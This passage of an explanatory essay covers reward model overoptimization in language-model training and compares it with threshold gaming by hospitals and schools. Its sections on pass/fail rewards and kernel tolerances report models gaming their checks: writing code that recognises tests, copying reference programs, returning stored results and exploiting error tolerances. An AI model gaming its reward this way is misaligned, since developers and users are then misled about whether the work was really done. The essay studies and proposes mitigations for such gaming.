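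The reinforcement learning formula gives a slower decline. The gain peaks 37% of the way to the point where it returns to zero, instead of halfway. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, for example, it peaks at d = 2.7 and returns to zero at d = 7.4. The formula cannot be right at the start of training, because it implies an infinitely steep rise there. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this, but found that the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

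Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then predicted the results for up to 60,000. They also found that β fell smoothly as the proxy grew, so larger reward models could withstand more optimization. A larger language model gained less from optimization but peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

KL divergence is a poor scale for comparing the two methods. Reinforcement learning increases it far more for the same gain, because some of the changes it makes affect neither score. When Gao and colleagues plotted the gold reward against the proxy score instead, the two methods looked much more similar, though reinforcement learning reached a higher peak. In their experiments, the KL penalty worked like stopping training early. It kept the model from moving far enough for the gold reward to decline, but did not improve the gold reward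 at any given KL divergence.

### Why the gold reward turns down

Random error in the proxy is not enough to explain the decline. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with the same variance. Answers with a proxy score of 4 then have an average gold reward of 2, and those with a score of 6 average 3. On average, half of any gain in the proxy score is noise, but the gold reward still rises.

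Gao and colleagues therefore attribute most of the decline to a different kind of error, which appears when optimization produces answers unlike those in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were always better in that data, the model may score very long answers highly even when length has stopped helping. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) supports this explanation. It describes a version of best-of-n sampling that lowers the score of unusual answers, and reports that quality kept improving as n increased, whereas with ordinary best-of-n it rose and then fell.

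Even rare errors can dominate, because drawing more samples makes it more likely that one of them turns up. Suppose an answer's gold reward equals its rank on the proxy, from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest, except that the top 1% of answers are nonsense worth zero. A random answer is worth 0.49 on average. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is worth 0.81 on average, because the chance that any of them is nonsense is only 10%. With 100 samples that chance is 63%, and the average falls to 0.36. With 1,000 samples, the highest-scoring answer is almost always nonsense.

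*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) states a theorem that the average gold reward under best-of-n sampling can have at most one turning point. The average can therefore rise steadily, fall steadily, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. According to the paper, the shape depends on whether the gold reward rises or falls with the proxy score at the bottom and at the top of the proxy's range.

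The theorem is too broad as stated, because it covers any gold reward that stays within fixed limits. If the top 0.01% of answers in the example are good and only those just below them are nonsense, the average gold reward is still 0.81 for the best of 10, but it drops to about 0.1 for the best of 1,000 and climbs to nearly 1 for the best of 100,000, so the curve turns twice. The theorem's conclusion holds if the gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score rises. This condition reasonably describes many reward models, but a developer can't know whether it holds without checking.

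The effect of overoptimization also depends on how common huge errors are in the reward model's scores. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) compares light-tailed errors, where huge errors are extremely rare, with heavy-tailed errors, where they are more common. With heavy tails, a model can get a very high average score by occasionally giving a hugely overrated answer. This hardly changes its KL divergence, and its answers are no better than before. With light-tailed errors that are independent of true quality, the gold reward can grow without limit as developers relax the KL penalty. The two reward models that Kwa and colleagues examined looked light-tailed, but they say that errors are probably not independent of quality in practice, so the gold reward could still decline.

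### Later tests of the curve

Some newer methods skip the separate reward model and train the language model directly on people's choices. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested three of them (DPO, IPO and SLiC) on summarizing Reddit posts. Instead of the gold reward, they used how often GPT-4 judged the model's summary better than a human-written one. This rate also rose and then fell as KL divergence grew. The models allowed to move furthest from their starting point often performed best a quarter of the way through a single pass over the data.

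The reinforcement learning formula fitted these results well, but the quadratic in d that Gao and colleagues had used for best-of-n fitted about equally well. The study is therefore better evidence for the rise and fall than for either formula. However, the largest model showed little or no decline when trained with IPO.

The pattern also appears outside text. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) examines models that choose physical actions from images and instructions. As the number of candidate actions grew, the chosen action was increasingly likely to be one whose predicted score was too high. Adding some randomness to the choice, instead of always taking the top score, helped only modestly.

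A survey, *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), calls the pattern remarkably consistent across training methods and model sizes. Its claim that too much training on a flawed score will eventually lower quality is too strong. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the counterexample of a score that overstates the quality of every answer by the same amount. The ranking is still correct, so choosing the top answer never does harm. The harm depends on whether the errors favour the answers that optimization is likely to find.

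Developers can also correct the proxy by collecting new human choices on the model's latest answers and training a new reward model on them. The American government did something similar when it dropped diagnoses that private insurers recorded unusually often. Gao and colleagues calculated that splitting a given distance d into k such rounds would add β·d·log k to the gold reward, if each round followed the same curve. By this formula, going from one round to two adds more than twice as much as going from three to four.

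In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of RLHF with a small language model and a much larger gold reward model. Overoptimization tended to shrink from round to round, and for most versions of the method the gains diminished after the third round, which roughly fits the prediction. Keeping the comparisons from every earlier round worked far better than the other ways of combining the data. Every version still showed a small amount of overoptimization after the fourth round.

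### How far the preference data reach

Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons led to better gold rewards, but did not find a clean formula for the effect. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their theory, the greatest possible gain grows roughly in proportion to

√min(log M, K),

where M is the number of comparisons and K is the KL divergence that the developer allows. While K is the smaller of the two, further optimization can help. Once K exceeds log M, the data cannot support any more. The limit rises very slowly, since 500 times as many comparisons, from 600 to 300,000, increase √(log M) by only 40%.

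To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained proxies on different numbers of comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward that each achieved with up to 8,192 samples. For the smallest proxy, √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, while M explained only 57.1%. But log M explained 99.0%, and did slightly better than √(log M) when the labels contained errors. The results for the larger proxies favoured the square root. The experiment therefore supports sharply diminishing returns to data more strongly than it supports this exact formula.

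The formula describes a plateau, not the decline that occurs when developers keep optimizing a faulty proxy after its data have stopped being informative. Aouad and colleagues selected or reweighted answers from an unchanged language model, and they leave tests with human judges and actual training for later work.

All these studies share the weakness of using another model's judgement in place of what people want. Gao and colleagues point out that their experiments miss any difference between the gold reward and real human intentions. The language models that Gao, Rafailov, Wolf, Aouad and their colleagues optimized were also small, with at most 7 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues warn that the trends may not hold for models that can deliberately manipulate the proxy.

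### A spike is a cross-section

The four-hour spike comes from millions of emergency visits under one set of fines, while the overoptimization curve follows one language model as the pressure on it increases. Because the reward has no threshold, a histogram of the model's scores at any one point should show no spike. A histogram of waits in a single year cannot show what hospitals would do if the fine doubled.

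Gaming can grow as gradually under a step reward as under a continuous one. In the step model from the first section, gaming per head is f·B/k under a bonus of B and b/k under linear pay of b per point, so both grow linearly with the stakes. With f = 1% and k = 1, raising the bonus from 50 to 200 raises gaming from 0.5 points per head to 2, the same increase as raising linear pay from 0.5 to 2 per point. The spike only doubles, from 10% of the population to 20%, because its height grows with the square root of the bonus. The rest of the increase comes from people moving twice as far on average.

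A single spike is not enough to determine this relationship. A spike of 20% fits both a bonus of 200 with k = 1 and a bonus of 50 with k = 0.25, where results are four times as easy to move. The amount of gaming is the same in both cases, but adding another 50 to the bonus would produce four times as much extra gaming in the second.

### When more pressure starts to do harm

Total gaming in this model always increases. The overoptimization curve turns down because it plots the gold reward, which combines benefit and harm. Pressure on institutions can also produce both benefit and harm. The four-hour limit, for example, led to unnecessary admissions and probably to fewer deaths.

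To include both in the model, suppose each point that people add to their results brings a real benefit of 1, but a person who moves d points also causes harm of 0.1·d², because people make the easy improvements first and take the worst shortcuts last. Under linear pay with k = 1, everyone moves b points, so the net benefit per person is b − 0.1b². This is the same as the best-of-n curve worked out earlier, because the harm was chosen to match it. The table sets linear pay at 1% of the bonus per point, so that people add the same total number of points under both rewards.

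| Bonus | Share of results in the spike | Points added per head | Net benefit, step reward | Net benefit, linear pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5 | 5% | 0.125 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| 50 | 10% | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.48 |
| 112.5 | 15% | 1.125 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 500 | 32% | 5 | −5.5 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 45% | 10 | −19.8 | 0 |

Under both rewards, net benefit rises and then falls as the stakes increase. The step reward passes its peak at a tenth of the stakes that the continuous reward does, because it makes a few people move a long way, and harm grows with distance. The size of the spike can't be used to predict the decline, because it keeps growing smoothly while net benefit rises, peaks and turns negative.

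The downturn in this model happens because harm grows faster than benefit. The shape of the reward affects only when the downturn begins. If every added point did the same harm, however far the person had already moved, the net benefit would be a straight line under both rewards, and more pressure would either always help or always hurt.

### Where the straight line breaks

The most important exception is a threshold that is out of reach, as the planned-care target was for most hospital trusts in 2020/21. If everyone in the model is at least 28 points short, as the median trust was that year, gaming stays at zero until the bonus reaches 392, then grows at its usual rate.

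The opposite happens when there is no one left to move over the threshold. If everyone who would honestly fail is within ten points of the line, a bonus of 50 brings them all over it, and a larger bonus causes no more gaming. Under linear pay, gaming would keep rising. Real distributions are also seldom flat. If people are more concentrated further below the line, gaming grows faster than the bonus as the bonus becomes large enough to move them.

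How fast gaming grows with the stakes also depends on its cost. If the cost rises with the cube of the distance instead of the square, quadrupling the stakes multiplies gaming by about 2.5 under a step reward and by 2 under linear pay. A fixed cost can even make gaming start more abruptly under linear pay than under a step reward, the opposite of what the spike and the curve suggest. With a fixed cost of 0.2, nobody games under linear pay until it reaches 0.63 per point, when everybody starts at once, while gaming under the step reward grows almost as smoothly as before. Higher stakes may also lead auditors and journalists to look more closely, which makes results harder to manipulate and slows the growth of gaming under either reward.

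### Data for a fair comparison

Comparing institutions with the overoptimization curve would require data on one threshold at several levels of stakes, along with an independent measure of the true goal. The existing studies each lack at least one of these. The fine for a late emergency patient in England fell in 2015, but the main study of waits and deaths uses data only up to 2013. New York City randomly chose which schools could earn staff bonuses, but this only compared schools with and without bonuses, rather than bonuses of several sizes. Pakistan's tax schedule had jumps of different sizes, but they applied at different incomes and so to different people.

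A suitable experiment would keep the four-hour limit everywhere and randomly assign hospitals to no fine or to one of at least three sizes of fine. The best-of-n formula has two unknowns, α and β, so two sizes would be enough to calculate them, and the third would test whether the curve was right. Death registrations could provide the independent measure.

The stakes and KL divergence would still be different scales, so comparing how soon hospitals and a language model reached their peaks would mean little. Gao and colleagues had the same problem with their two training methods, and solved it by plotting the gold reward against the proxy score. Researchers could likewise plot deaths against the share of patients who left within four hours. To observe a downturn, though, some of the fines would have to be high enough to harm patients, which no health service should agree to. Changes in fines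 that governments make for other reasons are a more realistic source of data, provided that somebody records individual waits and deaths before and after each change.

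## Training on pass or fail

In much of the training that teaches language models mathematics and programming, a program checks each answer and scores it one if it passes and zero if it fails. This is a step reward, like the fine for treating an emergency patient late, but it need not produce a spike at the threshold.

### Answers that a program can check

The Chinese developer DeepSeek described a well-known example in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). On 26,000 mathematics questions, the model received a reward of 1 if its final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise. DeepSeek graded multiple-choice science questions the same way and ran the model's programs against sets of tests. It left out mathematical proofs because their correctness is hard to check. An early version of the model, trained only with these checks and a reward for correct formatting, improved from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME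 2024, a difficult American mathematics competition.

DeepSeek avoided reward models for these subjects because it had found that long training runs lead a model to exploit the reward model's errors, which is the problem behind the overoptimization curve. It did use reward models for general requests such as creative writing, but only in the last 400 of the final stage's 1,700 steps, because it had found that more steps could lead to gaming. The same model therefore learned from both pass-or-fail and continuous rewards.

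Researchers at ByteDance and Tsinghua University used a similar rule in *DAPO* (2025), giving 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one. They rewrote their 17,000 mathematics problems so that every answer was a whole number, which a program can compare reliably. The practice continued in *Rate or Fate?* (2026), which trains a model on 10,239 programming problems with rewards of 0 or 1.

### A step without a scale

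The thresholds in hospitals, schools and companies divide an existing scale, such as minutes, marks or cents. A mathematics answer often has no such scale. If the correct answer is 145, a model that answers 144 gets a reward of zero, and so does one that answers 7. A histogram of the rewards has one bar at zero and another at one, and the second bar shows only how often the model passes, because no group of answers has "just passed".

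Programs can be placed on a rough scale by the share of tests they pass. But results would pile up at 100% even if developers rewarded each passed test separately, because a correct program passes every test. The bunching method assumes that results would be distributed smoothly without the threshold, so it would wrongly count correct programs as excess mass.

The step also disappears when we consider what training can change. A language model samples its answers, so it may solve a problem on three attempts out of ten. If its chance of passing is p, its expected reward is

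1 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = p.

A small change in the model changes p, the probability that an answer passes, only slightly, perhaps from 0.30 to 0.31. The expected reward therefore changes smoothly, even though each answer earns all or nothing.

### Where the learning signal falls

Training has more effect on some problems than on others. Suppose a single parameter θ determines the chance of passing through the logistic function, p = 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). The slope is

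dp/dθ = e^(−θ)/(1 + e^(−θ))² = p(1 − p).

The product p(1 − p) is largest when p is one half, where it equals 0.25, and it falls to 0.0475 when p is 0.05 or 0.95. The same small change in θ therefore raises the expected reward about five times as much on a problem the model solves half the time as on one it nearly always fails or solves.

DeepSeek and the DAPO researchers used algorithms that compare answers within a group. In GRPO (group relative policy optimization), the model writes G answers to one question, and the algorithm converts each reward r into

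A = (r − group mean) / group standard deviation.

Training then makes answers with a positive A more likely and answers with a negative A less likely. If all the answers pass, or all fail, every reward equals the mean, so the model learns nothing from the group. With eight answers, the chance of this is p⁸ + (1 − p)⁸, which is 66% when p is 0.05 or 0.95 and under 1% when p is 0.5. With 16 answers, as in both DeepSeek's and DAPO's training, the 66% falls to 44%.

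Such groups are common. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* (2026) reports on a model with 9 billion parameters that wrote four answers to each of a set of school mathematics problems. In 69% of 800 logged groups, the four answers were all right or all wrong. We would expect that share if every answer had a 91% chance of being right, or a 9% chance.

Groups with both passing and failing answers also produce updates of different sizes. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that the update's size is proportional to √(k(G − k))/G when k of the G answers pass. With eight answers, this factor is 0.33 if one passes and 0.5 if four do. For very large groups it approaches √(p(1 − p)), where p is the probability that an answer passes. *Goldilocks RL* (2026) uses this result to argue for problems of medium difficulty.

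The pass/fail reward does not determine this pattern by itself. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) shows that several algorithms raise different functions of p, the model's probability of answering a problem correctly. REINFORCE raises p itself. GRPO roughly raises the arcsine of √p, which gives more weight to very easy and very hard problems. Rejection sampling, which trains the model on its correct answers and discards the rest, roughly raises log p and so favours hard problems.

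The table applies their formulas to the logistic example, with eight answers per question. The last three columns give the average push on θ as a percentage of the push when p is 50%.

| Chance of passing | Unanimous groups | REINFORCE | GRPO | Rejection sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 92% | 4% | 6% | 15% |
| 5% | 66% | 19% | 25% | 64% |
| 20% | 17% | 64% | 73% | 134% |
| 50% | 0.8% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
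| 80% | 17% | 64% | 73% | 40% |
| 95% | 66% | 19% | 25% | 10% |

Rejection sampling pushes hardest on problems that the model solves about a quarter of the time. All three algorithms would give the same final result if the model could learn every problem perfectly, since each function is highest when p is 1. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer a function other than p itself.

### Problems and pupils

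The REINFORCE and GRPO columns have a hump like the one in Neal and Schanzenbach's model of a school, which fits the gains average pupils made in Chicago. In both training and teaching, effort has the most effect where it is most likely to turn a fail into a pass.

Teachers in the Chicago schools had limited time, so giving more of it to one pupil left less for another. In training, however, the pass-or-fail step applies to the reward for a single answer, and nobody decides to neglect the hard problems. A group of eight failed answers has no effect because it contains no successful answer to compare them with.

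The model's performance on easy and hard problems also does not necessarily suffer. A problem that it solves 95% of the time needs little more work. One that it solves 5% of the time may become easier as the model practises on others, and then produce more useful groups. A weak pupil cannot count on the same benefit, because the school year ends and what his classmates learn does not pass to him.

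The resemblance is closest for problems that the model almost never solves. If the probability of a correct answer is 0.001, 98% of groups of 16 answers contain no correct one. Davis and Recht point out that no refinement of the algorithm helps if neither the model nor its developers can produce a correct answer.

Developers can change the pattern with little effort. In DAPO, they discard unanimous groups and keep sampling until the batch is full of mixed ones. This raised the model's AIME score from 42% to 50%, a difference of between two and three problems out of 30, though the researchers averaged over 32 attempts at each. *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) goes further by giving extra weight to rare correct answers on hard problems, which takes fewer than 30 added lines of code. *Gradient Starvation in Binary-Reward GRPO* proposes replacing the comparison within the group with a fixed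 +1 for each pass and −1 for each fail, so that training still makes failed answers less likely when the whole group fails. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, advises developers to record the share of unanimous groups from the first step, since learning can stop while other measures of training still look normal.

### Passing without solving

Pass/fail rewards do not prevent gaming, because an answer can pass the check without solving the task. For instance, a model can write code that recognises the tests and returns the expected outputs. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) cites an audit of two public collections of programming tasks, in which 25% to 28.5% of the audited tasks accepted at least one wrong solution.

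Consistent errors in a checker do more harm than random ones. Suppose a checker passes 90% of correct answers and, by chance, 20% of wrong ones. If p is the probability that an answer is correct, the expected reward is 0.2 + 0.7p, so the signal is 30% weaker but still favours correct answers. But a weak set of tests accepts the same wrong program every time. That program gets the same reward as a correct one, so training does not steer the model from it towards a correct one.

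GRPO can make this worse on hard problems. When k of the G answers in a group pass, it gives each passing answer a weight of √((G − k)/k). In a group of eight, a lone pass has a weight of 2.6, but if four answers pass, each has a weight of 1. *Kevin* (2025) describes the consequence in models trained to write kernels, small programs that run calculations on graphics chips. A model with 7 billion parameters often copied the reference program instead of writing its own. When it couldn't produce a correct kernel, these copies were probably the only answers that earned any reward, so training reinforced them disproportionately. The researchers switched to a stronger model, but it still left the hard parts of some tasks to existing software, and they then gave such answers zero reward.

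Gaming in this case happens mainly on the problems furthest from an honest pass. In the step model of a bonus, people far below the line do nothing, because reaching it takes too much effort. But copying the reference program takes no more work on a hard task than on an easy one, so being far from an honest pass does not deter gaming.

*iCoder-27B* (2026) describes developers using a sharper step in the reward to reduce gaming. Their model had passed tasks by handing the calculation to existing software, and by writing a kernel that merely copied numbers. They gave detected exploits zero rather than a graded penalty, because an exploit that earned, say, 0.7 instead of 1 would still beat a failure. When they applied this rule to every task, it also rejected valid solutions to tasks that allowed partial use of existing software, so they limited it to tasks that prohibited such use.

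### Limits on length

Some training rewards put a threshold on a measured quantity, which makes a spike at the threshold possible. For example, developers often limit the length of an answer because long reasoning is slow and expensive. They measure length in tokens, the words and parts of words that a model produces.

*DLER* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) used the simplest rule, which gives zero reward to any answer longer than 4,000 tokens. At the start of training, all 16 answers received no reward on nearly half the problems, mostly because they were too long. Later, all 16 passed on nearly 40% of the problems. These easy problems then shortened answers to about 2,000 tokens, half the limit. When the researchers discarded problems on which all 16 answers received the same reward, as in DAPO, answers first became shorter and then grew to use more of the limit.

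The finished models' average answers ranged from about 1,630 to 3,550 tokens, depending on the test. These averages do not show whether answers bunched just below 4,000, and Liu and colleagues do not report the full distribution around the limit. There is reason to expect little bunching, because a model cannot choose an answer's exact length in advance. If the lengths of its answers to a problem have a standard deviation of 500 tokens, they need to average about 3,000 for 97.5% of them to stay within the limit.

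A histogram of answer lengths from training could also mislead. The software cuts answers off at 4,000 tokens, so those that would have been longer would form a tall bar of failures at the limit. To look for real bunching, researchers would have to let the trained model write past 4,000 tokens and count the answers on either side.

The closest published evidence is in work by Aggarwal and Welleck (2025), in *L1*, who trained a model to write answers of a requested length. The reward was

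1 if correct, otherwise 0, minus 0.0003 × |requested length − actual length|,

so missing the request by 1,000 tokens in either direction cost 0.3. They plotted the distribution of lengths for requests of 512, 1,024, 2,048 and 3,600 tokens and found that most answers came close. This is clustering at a target that the reward favours from both sides, so it is not evidence of bunching on the passing side of a limit. They also report an average error of about 3% on mathematics, but their formula compares the average length with the request. If half the answers were 50% too long and half 50% too short, the error would be zero.

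Other developers have adopted this kind of reward. *INTELLECT-2* (2025) describes a version with a few fixed targets, such as 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 tokens. The *HyperCLOVA X THINK Technical Report* (2025) reports training a model for about 300 steps on exact lengths and then about 100 on maximum lengths, with budgets from 1,024 to 16,384 tokens.

Aggarwal and Welleck replaced the hard limit for maximum lengths with a slope. A correct answer exactly at the requested maximum earns 0.5, a shorter one earns more, up to 1, and a longer one earns less, down to 0. The reward has no jump or bend at the maximum, so the model has no particular reason to stop there.

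DAPO's rule is a partial version of this. The penalty starts at 16,384 tokens and grows steadily to 1 at 20,480, where the software stops writing. A correct answer that finishes just before that limit earns about 0, while one cut off before the result earns −2. The gradual penalty softens the limit but leaves a drop of 2 points at the end. Adding this penalty raised the AIME score from 38% to 41%, though earlier changes could have affected the size of the gain.

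*Learning User Simulators with Turing Rewards* (2026) uses a gentler design to train a model to imitate messages that people wrote. The reward has no length penalty within a band around the length of the real message. Outside the band, the penalty grows steadily up to a cap of 0.25 or 0.40, depending on the data. The edges of the band are kinks, which should attract at most a small cluster. Once the penalty reaches its cap, moving further outside the band does not increase it, as with the hospital fine after four hours.

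The results of Liu and colleagues suggest that a model can learn without a gradual penalty, which Aggarwal and Welleck considered necessary. A hard limit still gives a useful signal whenever some answers in a group stay within it. Liu and colleagues also tried several shapes of penalty with the rest of their method unchanged. The shapes balanced accuracy and length differently, but none was better than another on both, and the hard limit did about as well as the more complex designs. In this setting, the training method mattered more than whether the penalty was abrupt or gradual.

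### Numerical tolerances

Correctness tests for kernels also have a threshold. Two correct kernels can give slightly different results because they round numbers differently, so the checker accepts any output close enough to the reference. Rewarding speed as well favors kernels that use up the permitted error, because calculations with fewer digits run faster.

In *SOL-ExecBench*, Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) set such tolerances from repeated runs of the reference programs, then had an AI agent try to make the kernels faster. They flagged 14.5% of its submissions for gaming. That figure covers every kind of gaming, so it does not measure how often the agent used up the permitted error, and it comes from an agent's search, not from training. *CUDA-L1* (2025) describes kernels produced in training that returned stored results from earlier inputs, and a few of those results were close enough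 to the right output to pass.

Whether a loss of precision matters depends on the later calculations that use the result. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) gives an example, and tests kernels inside complete AI systems for this reason. A kernel just within its tolerance could therefore be a sensible optimization or a harmful shortcut.

No one appears to have published a histogram of numerical errors around such a tolerance, so it is unknown whether they bunch just inside it. Developers could find out more easily than a health service could. They could train the same model twice, with one tolerance ten times as strict as the other, and check whether the errors shifted with the tolerance.

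### Capping and bending a continuous score

Developers also reshape the continuous scores of reward models. *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025) proposes a method called Preference As Reward, which compares the score r of a new answer with the score r_ref of a reference answer to the same question:

reward = 1 / (1 + exp(r_ref − r)).

The reward is the reward model's estimate of the chance that a person would prefer the new answer to a reference answer. In practice, the method averages this estimate over several reference answers. An answer that ties with the reference gets a reward of 0.5, and one that leads by five points gets 0.993. The first point of lead adds 0.23 to the reward, but the sixth adds only 0.004.

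The cap weakens the incentive to pursue extreme scores, where a reward model is most likely to be wrong. It also prevents the high average scores that Kwa and colleagues described from being reached in the same way, because even a hugely overrated answer earns at most 1.

The bend makes the reward more like a pass mark. Its slope is again p(1 − p), where p is now the estimated chance of beating the reference, so the incentive to improve is strongest for answers about as good as the reference and weaker for those much better or worse. Even a real improvement earns little if it is small and the answer is far below the reference. A developer who caps a continuous score to limit overoptimization therefore brings back some of the concentration of incentives that a linear reward avoids.

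The effect also depends on how the developer uses the score. In best-of-n sampling, the bend changes nothing, because the same answer still scores highest. GRPO can largely undo the bend. If two answers in a group lead the reference by five and seven points, their bent rewards are 0.9933 and 0.9991, but dividing by the group's standard deviation turns that difference into advantages of −1 and +1, the same as without the bend.
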